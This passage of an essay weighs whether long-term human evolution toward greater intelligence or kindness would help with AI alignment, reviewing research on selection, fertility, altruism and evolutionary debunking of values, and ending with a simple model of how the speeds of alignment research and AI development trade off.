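Experiments on animal intelligence show how easily selection can miss its target. In the 1920s and 1930s, Robert Tryon at Berkeley bred one line of rats for making few errors in a particular maze and another for making many. After about seven generations, the error scores of the "bright" and "dull" lines overlapped little. In 1949, L. V. Searle tested their descendants on other tasks. The bright rats weren't better in general, and some of the difference between the lines came from how hungry or fearful the rats were. A population that selected for IQ scores might likewise get very good at IQ tests without becoming more intelligent in general.

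The closest experiment to the human case used guppies. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred them for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and after only two generations the brains of the two lines differed by 9%. Large-brained females did better at a task that required telling two quantities apart, though critics questioned whether it measured cognition in general. The drawbacks were clearer, as large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer young in their first broods. Later work by the same group found that large-brained fish also had weaker immune defences and shorter lives.

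Whether a larger brain benefits a guppy depends on its environment and sex. In a tank with plenty of food and no predators, natural selection would quickly have undone the gains in brain size. In a larger pool with predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained females, but large-brained males did not survive better than small-brained males.

### Algernon's law

Any simple change that would make people much more intelligent probably has an evolutionary disadvantage, according to a principle named by Yudkowsky. Otherwise, natural selection would already have made the change. He named the principle after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes the mouse and then a man brilliant, but the effect doesn't last and the mouse dies.

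Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of argument in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), a chapter about how to judge proposed human enhancements. They think there is reason to be suspicious of an enhancement that evolution apparently failed to produce, but that this suspicion can sometimes be answered. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait that did hunter-gatherers more harm than good is now worth having. The traits people value may differ from those that leave the most descendants. Or the improvement may never have evolved because the necessary mutation never occurred, there was too little time, or the intermediate forms were worse than the existing one.

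Food is a good example of changed conditions. According to *How minimal is our intelligence?*, the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen and 25% of its glucose. In a five-year-old, it takes about two thirds of the energy the body uses at rest. If a brain 50% larger needed 50% more energy, an adult who eats 2,000 calories a day would need roughly 200 more, about the amount in two bananas. A forager in a bad season could starve without those extra calories, but most people in rich countries would benefit from eating 200 fewer.

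Birth is a harder constraint on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Before modern surgery, a head that was too large often killed them both. Caesareans have weakened this limit. Mikhailova cites an estimate by Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues (2016) that cases of babies too large for the birth canal have increased by 0.5% since the 1950s as a result, although this figure comes from a mathematical model, not a count of births. Humans could also evolve to have more of their brain growth happen after birth, but this would make childhood even longer and more helpless.

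Some trade-offs may be genetic. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied regions that make up less than 0.1% of the genome and changed rapidly in humans' ancestors before the split from Neanderthals. In 350 American schoolchildren, variants in these regions explained about 4% of the differences in the ability to repeat a sentence, roughly as much as the rest of the genome put together. The regions show signs of balancing selection over the past 20,000 years, meaning that selection has kept different versions in circulation. Casten and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off, because selection should otherwise have made the helpful versions universal. The initial sample was small for such a striking result, but they found related effects in much larger groups.

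Many helpful variants may be rare or only moderately common because selection on them has been too weak to spread them. *How minimal is our intelligence?* therefore goes too far in its broader claim that any variant that affects IQ and still comes in several common versions probably has a drawback, because otherwise the better version would have replaced the others. Suppose a variant adds 0.15 IQ points, as each would if 10,000 equal ones affected intelligence. With selection as weak as the ancient DNA suggests, it would give its carriers an advantage of about 3 in 100,000 and take about 33,000 generations, or over 900,000 years, to spread. Reich explains that in a population of 1,000, chance moves frequencies by about one part in 1,000 every generation and outweighs any weaker selection. By the same rule, chance would have outweighed an advantage of 3 in 100,000 for most of prehistory, when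 humans' ancestors had an effective population of around 10,000.

Algernon's law is a good reason to doubt that a single drug or mutation could add, say, 30 IQ points without drawbacks, but it's a much weaker objection to adding up thousands of tiny changes. Reich thinks there is probably "more room at the top" for intelligence, as there is for height and most other complex traits, but expects strong disadvantages from pushing any of them very far.

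### When the existing variation runs out

If selection continues for much longer than a few thousand years, the better versions of some variants become universal and no longer contribute to the differences between people. The genetic SD shrinks, heritability falls and each generation gains less.

New mutations replace some of the genetic variation that is lost. In the animals and plants where biologists have measured it, the genetic variance that mutation adds each generation is very roughly a thousandth of the variance due to environment. A population with no genetic variation in intelligence would need on the order of a thousand generations, or 28,000 years, to build up about as much as exists today. That's too slow to matter much in 3,000 years, but in a million years it could happen more than thirty times.

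A large population also gives selection more mutations to act on. Reich estimates that people alive today carry about 240 billion new mutations from a single generation, in a genome of only 3 billion letters. Nearly every single-letter change that a person can survive therefore already exists in somebody, whereas small prehistoric populations might have had to wait hundreds of generations for a particular one. But even in a large population, a mutation with an advantage of one in 10,000 still needs about 10,000 generations, or 280,000 years, to spread.

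Most new mutations that affect the brain are harmful, so mutation also pulls the average down. Selection has to remove the damage before it can improve anything. Over a million years, the main limit would probably be the side effects of selecting on the available variation, rather than its supply.

### A few points a generation for a million years

The forum commenter who imagined a world state raising intelligence for a million years described that period as ten thousand generations, each gaining a few IQ points. The commenter said this already happens naturally and that compounding the Flynn effect would hardly be difficult.

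At about 28 years per generation, a million years is roughly 36,000 generations, which is more than the commenter assumed. The extra time doesn't help the proposal, because a gain of three IQ points per generation would add up to more than 100,000 points, a meaningless figure. Even the model that allows an IQ of about 1,600 would reach its limit after 500 generations, or 14,000 years.

The more important mistake concerns the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century that James Flynn documented in many countries. Scores rose by about three points per decade, or over eight points in a 28-year generation, so test makers had to keep making the tests harder to hold the average at 100.

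Selection couldn't have caused the Flynn effect. With a heritability of 0.5, a gain of about 8.5 IQ points in one generation would require parents to average about 17 points above their generation's average, as they would if only the top third or so of the population had children. *How minimal is our intelligence?* suggests that a population with plentiful food might shift towards variants for higher IQ within a few generations and show something similar to the Flynn effect, but a gain that fast would require equally strong selection.

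Evidence from families also points to the environment. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the test scores of Norwegian men called up for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then began to fall, and the same rise and fall appeared between brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so neither trend could be due to cleverer or less clever people having more children. Likely causes of the rise include more schooling, better nutrition, fewer childhood infections and more practice at the kind of abstract puzzles in the tests. Gains were largest on these puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so intelligence probably rose less than the scores did.

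Environmental gains of this kind don't compound the way the commenter hoped. A child who gets enough iodine benefits from it, but her children don't inherit a higher genetic baseline, and the same improvement can't raise them any further. The gains disappear if conditions get worse, and the Norwegian results show that they can also stop or reverse while a country is getting richer.

### What happened in the last three million years

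Hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, are the only real example of selection on human-like brains over such a long time. Around three million years ago, australopithecines, small apes that walked upright, had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres. Human brains today average about 1,350 cubic centimetres, three times as large.

Because brains tend to grow in proportion to their size, it makes sense to measure the increase in ratios. Within a population, brain volume has an SD of about 10% of the average. Tripling it is then

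$$\frac{\ln 3}{0.1} \approx 11 \text{ SDs}$$

Spread over about 107,000 generations, the increase in brain size was 0.0001 SD per generation. One of the most dramatic changes in the fossil record was about twenty times slower than the change in intelligence scores since the end of the last glacial period, and 500 times slower than the example from the breeder's equation. If those with larger brains had more children at a constant rate, the difference would have been less than one child per thousand people.

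Selection was almost certainly much stronger than that at times. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed in 1983 that, in many kinds of animals, measured rates of evolution are slower over longer periods. A trait may change quickly in one direction for a few generations, but over a million years it goes back and forth, stalls when further change would do more harm than good, and starts changing again when conditions do, such as when diet improves. The long-term average includes these reversals and pauses, so it is lower than the rate during bursts of change.

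At the average hominin pace, brain volume would grow about 1.4-fold over another million years, to some 1,950 cubic centimetres. That wouldn't necessarily make people much more intelligent, because brain volume and IQ correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3 in people today. If only size changed, four standard deviations more volume would predict about one standard deviation more intelligence, or 15 IQ points. This estimate is probably too low, since australopithecines differed from modern humans by far more than three standard deviations of intelligence. Evolution must have reorganised the brain as well as enlarging it, and could do so again.

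But there's little sign that human brains are still getting larger. Skulls from Morocco that are about 300,000 years old held brains within the modern range, and Neanderthals' brains were at least as large as ours. The enlargement had slowed or stopped more than ten thousand generations before anyone built a computer, although people with brains of that size went on to develop agriculture, mathematics and science.

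## Whether natural selection would favour intelligence and humane values

Natural selection favours only traits whose carriers leave more surviving children, so a long wait isn't enough by itself to make people better, though the evolutionary argument often assumes it is. Suppose one sister has one child and develops a vaccine that saves a million lives, while the other has four children and does nothing so important. The vaccine does almost nothing to spread the gene variants that made the first sister a good scientist, because nearly all the people it saves are other people's children.

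Geneticists express the point with the Robertson-Price identity:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is a person's inherited value for a trait, $w$ is their number of children divided by the average for their generation, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the trait's average by the next generation. If people have 3% fewer children for each SD they are above the average, the average falls by 0.03 SD in a generation. If a trait isn't correlated with the number of children, its average doesn't change, however useful the trait is.

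### Schooling and test scores today

Iceland has the best records for measuring this, because its genealogies cover nearly everyone born there since 1910. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, compared the polygenic scores for schooling of 109,120 Icelanders with the number of children they had. For each SD of the score, women had 0.084 fewer children, out of an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer, out of 2.73. Since a child gets half its variants from each parent, the average score falls by

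$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.084}{2.84} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.054}{2.73} \approx 0.025 \text{ SD per generation}$$

People with high scores also had their children later, so their variants took longer to reach the next generation. Allowing for this delay, Kong and colleagues estimated the decline at about 0.010 SD per decade. The scores of people born since 1940 fell by 0.012 SD per decade, which matches the estimate within the margin of error. Including people born earlier would have exaggerated the decline, because high scorers live longer and more of them survived to give DNA.

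Most of the effect came from early births. The association between the score and the number of children disappears if we leave out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger. Among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so time spent in school explains only part of the effect. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly measures a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

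The score explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If all the relevant variants explain 30%, and the unmeasured ones are linked to having fewer children in the same way, the inherited tendency toward more schooling is falling by $0.010 \times \sqrt{30/3.74}$, or 0.028 SD per decade. Kong and colleagues estimate that this would lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade. The Flynn effect raised IQ scores about ten times as fast over much of the same period, so nobody would have noticed the decline. The 0.3 figure is probably too high, because direct genetic effects account for only part of what a schooling score predicts.

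American studies point the same way. Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, estimated that selection among people born between 1931 and 1953 was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, used 68 scores for 8,827 white Americans. After correcting for the scores' imprecision, they estimated a genetic decline in cognitive performance of 0.055 SD per generation, or about 0.6 IQ points, but said that this "can only be considered a guess". Using counts of people's siblings and grandchildren, they also found a similar pattern of selection in the generations before and after.

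In a much larger British study, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank. Several average scores moved by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who volunteered could have produced some of that change. For a more direct test, they compared the scores with how many children people had, weighting the volunteers to resemble the whole population, and found clear associations for 23 of the 33 scores. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health were associated with fewer children.

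### Wages and family size

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain these results with an economic theory. A lawyer who takes a year off to look after a baby gives up more income than a cashier does, which is a reason to have fewer children (the substitution effect). But the lawyer can also afford more children (the income effect).

In the simplest version of their model, each child takes up a share $b$ of a parent's time, so someone with a full-time wage of $W$ and $N$ children has an income of $Y = (1-bN)W$. People value both income and children, and their total satisfaction is $u(Y) + aN$. When the wage rises, the appeal of one more child changes by

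$$-b\,u'(Y) - bY\,u''(Y)$$

The first term is the substitution effect, which is negative, and the second is the income effect, which is positive because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. If $u$ takes a form economists often use, the sum becomes $-b(1-\sigma)Y^{-\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When $\sigma$ is a little below 1, a higher wage makes children less appealing, but the effect weakens as income grows. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, for example, the effect is two thirds smaller for someone with four times the income.

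The British results fit this well. Selection was strongest among people with low incomes or little education, younger parents and people without a partner, and it reversed among older parents. The American results fit only partly. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found stronger selection among poorer and unmarried people, but not among less educated people or younger parents. They also found the pattern in a generation that had its children before the large welfare programmes of the 1960s, so those programmes can't have started it.

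### Men in Norway and Estonia

Norwegian men who scored higher on conscription tests of cognitive ability started families later but had more children, mainly because so many of the lowest-scoring men had none. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023) reported this in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, using test scores and population registers for men born between 1950 and 1981. The pattern held throughout, even though Norwegians were having fewer children and having them later.

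*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) reports that Estonian women with only primary education had about 0.4 more children than women with degrees, and nearly one more among those born in 1959. Among men born since the 1950s, however, those with degrees had the most children. The register misses some fathers, and if most of these have little education, the advantage of educated men is smaller than it looks. Sons and daughters both inherit from both parents, so opposite selection in the two sexes partly cancels out.

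These two studies measured test scores and schooling, not DNA, and the two kinds of evidence can disagree. A serious childhood illness might lower both a man's test score and his chance of marrying. Low scorers would then have fewer children even without selection on the variants that affect intelligence. In Iceland, men with higher genetic scores had fewer children, but among men with the same genetic score, those with more schooling had slightly more. So the Norwegian result shows that able people don't always have smaller families, but not that the genetic trend there is upward.

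Mikhailova reports that the largest genetic study of fertility, with 785,604 people of European ancestry, found no selection against educational attainment. But that study looked for single variants with a detectable effect on the number of children people have, and selection on schooling could consist of thousands of effects too small for it to detect. Selection probably did weakly oppose variants linked to schooling in several rich countries during the twentieth century, though there is little evidence either way for most of the world.

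### A thousand years at these rates

At 28 years per generation, the published rates convert as follows:

| Evidence | Reported change | SDs per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, schooling score | −0.010 SD per decade | −1.0 |
| The same, extended to all variants | −0.028 SD per decade | −2.8 |
| Beauchamp, schooling | −1.5 months per generation | about −1.8, if an SD of schooling is 2.5 years |
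| Hugh-Jones and Edwards, cognitive performance | −0.055 SD per generation | −2.0 |
| Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, several scores | 0.05 SD in 30 years, up or down | 1.7, up or down |
| Ancient DNA, schooling score | +0.63 SD in 10,000 years | +0.06 |

On these figures, the Icelandic schooling score has been falling about 16 times as fast as such scores rose in the ancient DNA. A century of decline would undo about 1,600 years of the earlier rise.

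But the decline is unlikely to last a thousand years. At 0.3 IQ points per decade, the average would fall by 90 points in 3,000 years, to 10. People with such low IQs couldn't run the universities, offices and contraceptive factories that linked schooling to small families, so the cause of the trend would disappear long before then. Beauchamp warns against projecting his estimate beyond a single generation.

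The causes are already changing. The Icelandic effect depended on births to very young parents, and the teenage birth rate in the United States has fallen by more than three quarters since 1991. The British data cover only people born before 1970. The meaning of a schooling score may also change, since cognitive ability became less closely linked to education among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*. Stone, in *Are We Headed Towards ‘Idiocracy’?*, calls the negative link between ability and fertility "a flash in the pan" that applied only to people born in certain years. Stone may be right, but a few decades of newer data aren't enough to establish that.

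Selection for wanting large families will probably last. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted them. Now the number they have depends much more on how many they want, so variants that make people want large families should spread. A love of children is a good trait, but it wouldn't help anyone to align AI. Bostrom suggested in a 2002 paper on existential risks that humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he called *Homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring". He thought this was unlikely to matter because genetic engineering would arrive first, but it could matter a great deal in a society that rejected genetic engineering and waited for evolution instead.

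### The dispute over "dysgenic" fertility

Older writing on this subject uses "dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", to describe a tendency for less able people to have more children. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray claimed a "professional consensus" that the United States had experienced dysgenic pressures for most or all of the twentieth century. *The Bell Curve Revisited* quotes this passage and sets out to test the claim. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also used the word, concluding that male fertility in Norway was not dysgenic.

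Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, accept that the findings deserved publication but object to framing them as "dysgenic fertility". They say this framing lends scientific respectability to the beliefs that higher cognitive ability is desirable, that society would suffer if selection favoured lower ability, and that tests measure a single ability fixed by genes. They call the first two value judgements, and note that higher ability is associated with some bad outcomes, such as Parkinson's disease and being bullied at work. On the third, they point out that polygenic scores reflect culture, ancestry and family circumstances. They also connect the idea with its history, which includes forced sterilisation and the Nazi murders.

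Whether men with low test scores have more children is a factual question, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg's data contradicted the eugenicists' claim that they do. They have a good defence here, because a claim that evidence can refute isn't purely ideological. But Sear and Townsend are right to object to the word "dysgenic", because it condemns the change it describes. If people who score lower have more children, they are better adapted in the biological sense.

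The evolutionary argument about AI also depends on a value judgement, but a narrower one. Its premise is that more able people would find a particular technical problem easier, which could be true without their being worth more than anyone else. The argument would not justify interfering with anyone's freedom to have children.

### How altruism evolves, and for whom

Biologists have found several ways that natural selection can favour people who help others to their own disadvantage, though it might seem that selection should remove this tendency. Each of these ways favours helping some people more than others.

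The best known is kin selection, which William Hamilton set out in 1964. A variant that makes people help their relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. It does so when

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the relative, both measured in surviving children, and $r$ is how closely they are related. Suppose helping costs one child and gains the relative three. For a full sibling, $r$ is 0.5 and $rb$ is 1.5, so the variant spreads. For a first cousin, $r$ is 0.125 and $rb$ is less than 0.4, so it doesn't. For a stranger, $r$ is about zero, and no benefit is large enough.

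Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that natural selection can also favour helping people who return the help. In simple models this happens when $pb > c$, where $p$ is the chance of meeting again, $b$ is the benefit of being helped and $c$ is the helper's loss. If the benefit is three times the loss, $p$ has to be more than a third. Reputation extends this to people who never meet again, because others hear who was generous. But neither battery hens nor people who will be born in 500 years can return help or tell others about it.

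People also choose whom to work with. In 2013 Nicolas Baumard and colleagues argued that this could explain the sense of fairness. A hunter who takes too much of the meat loses his partners to fairer hunters, while one who takes too little goes hungry, so selection favours an even split. This pressure works only between people who can find other partners. Slave owners, for example, have often been scrupulously fair to each other but not to their slaves, who couldn't leave for a better master.

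Competition between groups can favour larger sacrifices. Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to die for each other would defeat most other tribes. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tested a version of the idea in 2007 by simulating small groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruism and hostility tended to evolve together. The simulated populations spent most of their time dominated by either altruists who fought their neighbours or selfish people who traded peacefully. Tolerant altruists, the people one would most want building AI, seldom became common.

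These mechanisms favour helping only some people, but people's feelings don't follow those limits exactly. Humans evolved to feel tender towards babies, and since most babies our ancestors met were relatives, the feeling didn't need to distinguish relatives from others. So people now adopt unrelated children and rescue kittens. Concern for strangers may have a similar origin, extended by reasoning and culture. If so, further natural selection could easily make people less humane. Wherever caring for strangers reduces the number of children people have, selection will slowly narrow their sympathies, and a million years is long enough for that to happen.

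There is little evidence on whether this is happening now. The 68 American scores included one for antisocial behaviour and one for narcissism, and neither was clearly associated with the number of children people had. The score most strongly associated with having more children was for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which doesn't measure kindness. The study included fewer than 9,000 people, so it could have missed weak selection in either direction.

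### Whether humans domesticated themselves

The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives a more hopeful account in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), arguing that selection has already made humans gentler. He distinguishes reactive aggression, such as lashing out at an insult, from proactive aggression, such as planning an ambush. Chimpanzees in the same community attack each other hundreds of times more often than people in small-scale societies do, but humans are extremely good at planned killing. Wrangham thinks that once our ancestors had language, the weaker men in a group could conspire to kill a bully. Over thousands of generations, such executions would have removed the genetic variants that made men hot-tempered.

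The breeder's equation shows that killing the most aggressive men could make later generations less aggressive. Suppose each generation killed the most aggressive 1% of men before they had children. Average aggression would then be 0.027 standard deviations (SD) lower among fathers than among all men. If women weren't selected, the difference for parents of both sexes would be half as large. With a heritability of 0.5, aggression would fall by 0.007 SD per generation, or about two thirds of an SD in a hundred generations.

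Supporters of the hypothesis compare humans with domestic animals, which often have smaller faces and teeth than their wild relatives. Human brow ridges have shrunk over roughly the last 80,000 years. In 2019 Matteo Zanella and colleagues linked the modern human face to a gene called *BAZ1B*, which is in the stretch of DNA missing in Williams syndrome, a condition that makes people unusually friendly. But cooking and softer food could also have made faces and teeth smaller, and the dispute over the Russian foxes casts doubt on whether domestication produces a consistent set of physical changes. Dor Shilton and colleagues argued in 2020 that humans evolved better self-control, not weaker emotions. Strong self-control can help a person be ruthless as well as gentle, depending on the situation.

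Domestic animals also tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues claimed in 2021 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the next year and found no such decline. If tameness generally came with smaller brains, selection for gentler people might make them less intelligent, but the human evidence doesn't establish that link.

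Even if Wrangham is right, the killings he describes would not quite have selected for humane values. They would have favoured men who could calmly plan a killing with allies, so this selection could have reduced impulsive violence while leaving the capacity for war intact. Someone who misused a powerful AI would be more likely to do it by careful planning than in a fit of temper.

### Bostrom's warning about undirected evolution

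Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that we can't assume evolution tends towards forms of life we'd consider more valuable. Evolution has produced people, music and friendship, but it could also eliminate them if something else reproduced faster.

His examples mostly involve minds running on computers, because biological evolution is slow and such minds could copy themselves in minutes. In one scenario, these minds become more efficient by replacing parts of themselves with standard software modules. A mind might buy a better module for arithmetic, then for planning, and eventually for everything else. Each replacement makes it more competitive, but at some point nobody is conscious any more, even though the advanced economy continues to run.

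In the other scenario, the minds remain conscious but give up everything that makes life worth living. Humans spend a lot of effort on humour, dancing, art and conversation. Bostrom suggests that some of these evolved as displays, because a good joke is hard to fake and shows that the teller is clever. If minds could inspect each other's abilities directly, the displays would be a waste of time, and minds that only worked would outcompete the rest.

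Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and both depend on competition so intense that even small luxuries are fatal. Biological humans are a long way from that, and many of the things people value, such as affection for their children, help them reproduce. But in biological humans too, selection keeps what we value only while it helps us reproduce, and conditions will change many times over a million years.

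His remedy also creates a problem for the plan to wait. He argues that preventing such outcomes might require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could change the rules of competition so that valuable ways of life were no longer at a disadvantage. For example, it might tax the pure workers and subsidise everyone else. A society that did this would be steering its own evolution towards a goal chosen in advance, so the quality of the result would depend on the values of the people who chose that goal, not on those of their improved descendants.

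### Whether evolved values deserve trust

Sharon Street's paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that more evolution would bring people closer to the truth about what is good. Most people think, for instance, that they have special duties to their own children. Ancestors who felt that way left more descendants than those who didn't, and this explains the feeling whether or not the duties exist. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

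Street aims the argument at moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks. They face a choice:

1. They can say that selection had no relation to the moral truth. Then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes.
2. They can say that selection favoured people who perceived the moral truth. But this is worse science than the simpler explanation that certain attitudes helped people to have children. That explanation doesn't need any moral truths.

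Careful reflection might correct the errors, but Street replies that we can only assess one value by relying on others, which selection has also influenced. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. David Enoch defended realism against this argument in 2010. He argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, and selection pushed us towards valuing what promotes survival, then our values will roughly match the truth even if nobody has perceived it. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths.

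Michael Dale and Bradford Saad applied such arguments to AI in their 2024 paper *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If evolution discredits some human values, it is harder to say what an AI should be aligned with. An AI that learns from human feedback will pick up people's favouritism towards their own group along with their other values. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several competing moral outlooks share influence over what the AI does, so that a mistake in one isn't decisive.

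The argument seems to count equally against our values and our descendants'. Selection shaped both, so it isn't evidence that either is closer to the truth. This already weakens the case for waiting for further evolution, since another million years of a process that doesn't track moral truth gives no reason to expect moral improvement. If Street is right that value depends on attitudes, waiting looks even less attractive, because descendants with very different attitudes would, by our standards, just have different values and wouldn't have discovered anything we had missed.

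We also have some reason to trust our successors' values less. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that selection can't easily explain the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, because people who acted on it would do worse than those who favoured their families. They think people reached this belief by reasoning, so the debunking argument doesn't undermine it. Culture could have biased it in other ways, but it at least goes against the biological pressure, as does the view that there's nothing wrong with having no children. Present humans hold such views partly because their circumstances have changed faster than selection could respond.

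Natural selection would have much longer to work on our descendants. If views like these consistently led people to have fewer children over thousands of generations, selection would favour people who found such views unconvincing. Selection could then explain more of the surviving values without assuming they were true. Greater intelligence might offset this by helping people notice when a moral belief was only convenient, but it could also help them find better arguments for keeping it.

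## Whether more capable or kinder people would align AI better

Even if selection made people much more intelligent or much kinder, that would help with AI only if such people were better at aligning it. This fourth premise of the argument is less obvious than it seems, because the same people would also be building the AI.

### Foresight instead of trial and error

Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that greater ability would probably help people more with aligning AI than with building it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains why. Engineers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, often without knowing why a change helped. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, researchers might not get a second attempt, so they would have to foresee its failures. More intelligent people are better at the planning, abstract reasoning and mathematics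 this requires.

McAleese adds that more intelligent people might be more likely to see why alignment matters. There's little sign of this among today's most intelligent people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea, and a difference in intelligence probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

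The point about trial and error is stronger, but it depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If a mildly dangerous AI fails in the same ways a superintelligence would, researchers can practise on the weaker system. McAleese suggests opening more of alignment to trial and error by turning vague worries into concrete tests and splitting hard problems into parts that many moderately talented people can solve. Exceptional ability would matter less to the extent that this succeeds.

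Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can succeed for the hardest part, which is why they worry so much that researchers can't tell real solutions from apparent ones. This could matter more than a shortage of ideas. Suppose, for example, that one in 100 proposed solutions would work, and researchers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Only about 8% of the solutions they accept will work. Doubling the share of good proposals would raise that figure to about 16%, while instead accepting only 1% of the bad ones would raise it to about 48%.

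In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can get hard things right with little feedback. He worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground.

Einstein is an awkward example, though, because he spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that didn't work. Keith Stanovich and colleagues also reported in 2013 that people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side, which can lead them to trust a wrong idea, has very little to do with how intelligent they are. Much greater intelligence might still reduce this bias, but the differences in intelligence we can observe today don't show that it would.

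### When ability speeds up both kinds of work

More capable people would also build AI sooner, which could cancel the benefit. A simple model can illustrate when it would. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He calls these figures very uncertain.

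Suppose that developers working at today's pace would need 20 more years to build a superintelligence, and that the risk starts at 50%. Let greater ability multiply the speed of alignment research by $a$ and the speed of AI development by $c$. Superintelligence then arrives after $20/c$ years, and in that time researchers do as much alignment work as they would do in $20a/c$ years today. The risk when it arrives, in percent, is

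$$50 - 20\,\frac{a}{c}$$

| Alignment speed-up, $a$ | AI speed-up, $c$ | Years until superintelligence | Alignment work done, in today's years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 37% |

Making everyone ten times faster would only bring the same outcome sooner. The benefit depends only on the ratio $a/c$, so people three times as good at alignment could be safer or less safe than we are, depending on how much better they are at building AI. The argument about foresight is a reason to expect the ratio to be above one, but nobody has measured it.

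An equal speed-up might even do harm, because some precautions don't get faster when people think faster. Legislatures take months or years to pass a law, and the public needs time to notice how a new technology is affecting them. If superintelligence arrives in two years instead of 20, there's much less time for either.

The ratio would also depend on who became more able. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a chosen group of researchers who would work only on alignment. If these researchers doubled the speed of alignment research and nobody else changed, the risk in the model would fall from 30% to 10%. Evolution can't be limited to one group like this, so a thousand generations of selection for intelligence would increase the ability of AI developers as much as that of the people trying to make AI safe.

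Waiting for evolution would require a halt to AI development, during which $c$ doesn't matter. But a halt that long would also make further evolution unnecessary. On McAleese's figures, researchers with present abilities would bring the risk down to about zero within 50 years, whereas evolution would need thousands of years to make people noticeably different.

The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that people like us would never solve alignment, or would never know that they had. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this claim when they say that augmentation might make it possible to solve the problem at all. In the model, the claim would mean that today's rate of progress is zero, so speeding up present work wouldn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about some part of alignment, but it's hard to tell a problem that people can't solve from one they haven't yet solved after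 only a few decades of study.

### Skill or coordination

Even a complete technical solution might not be enough. A company might know how to build a safe system but need six months longer to build it than an unsafe one. If its managers expect a competitor to overtake them in that time, they may build the unsafe version, and having cleverer engineers can't remove that temptation.

Greater ability could still help indirectly. If it let researchers cut the delay from six months to two weeks, far more companies would accept it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, invites biotechnologists to help with Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal. It suggests that smarter people would also design better treaties, laws and professional rules. It adds that there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI if human scientists were making very rapid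 progress in medicine and technology.

It is reasonable to hope that more capable people would write better AI treaties, but they would probably also be better at hiding a data centre from inspectors. Faster medical progress could also be expected to weaken one motive for rushing AI development, the wish to cure diseases, but a government that feared a rival's AI would fear it just as much as before.

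### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

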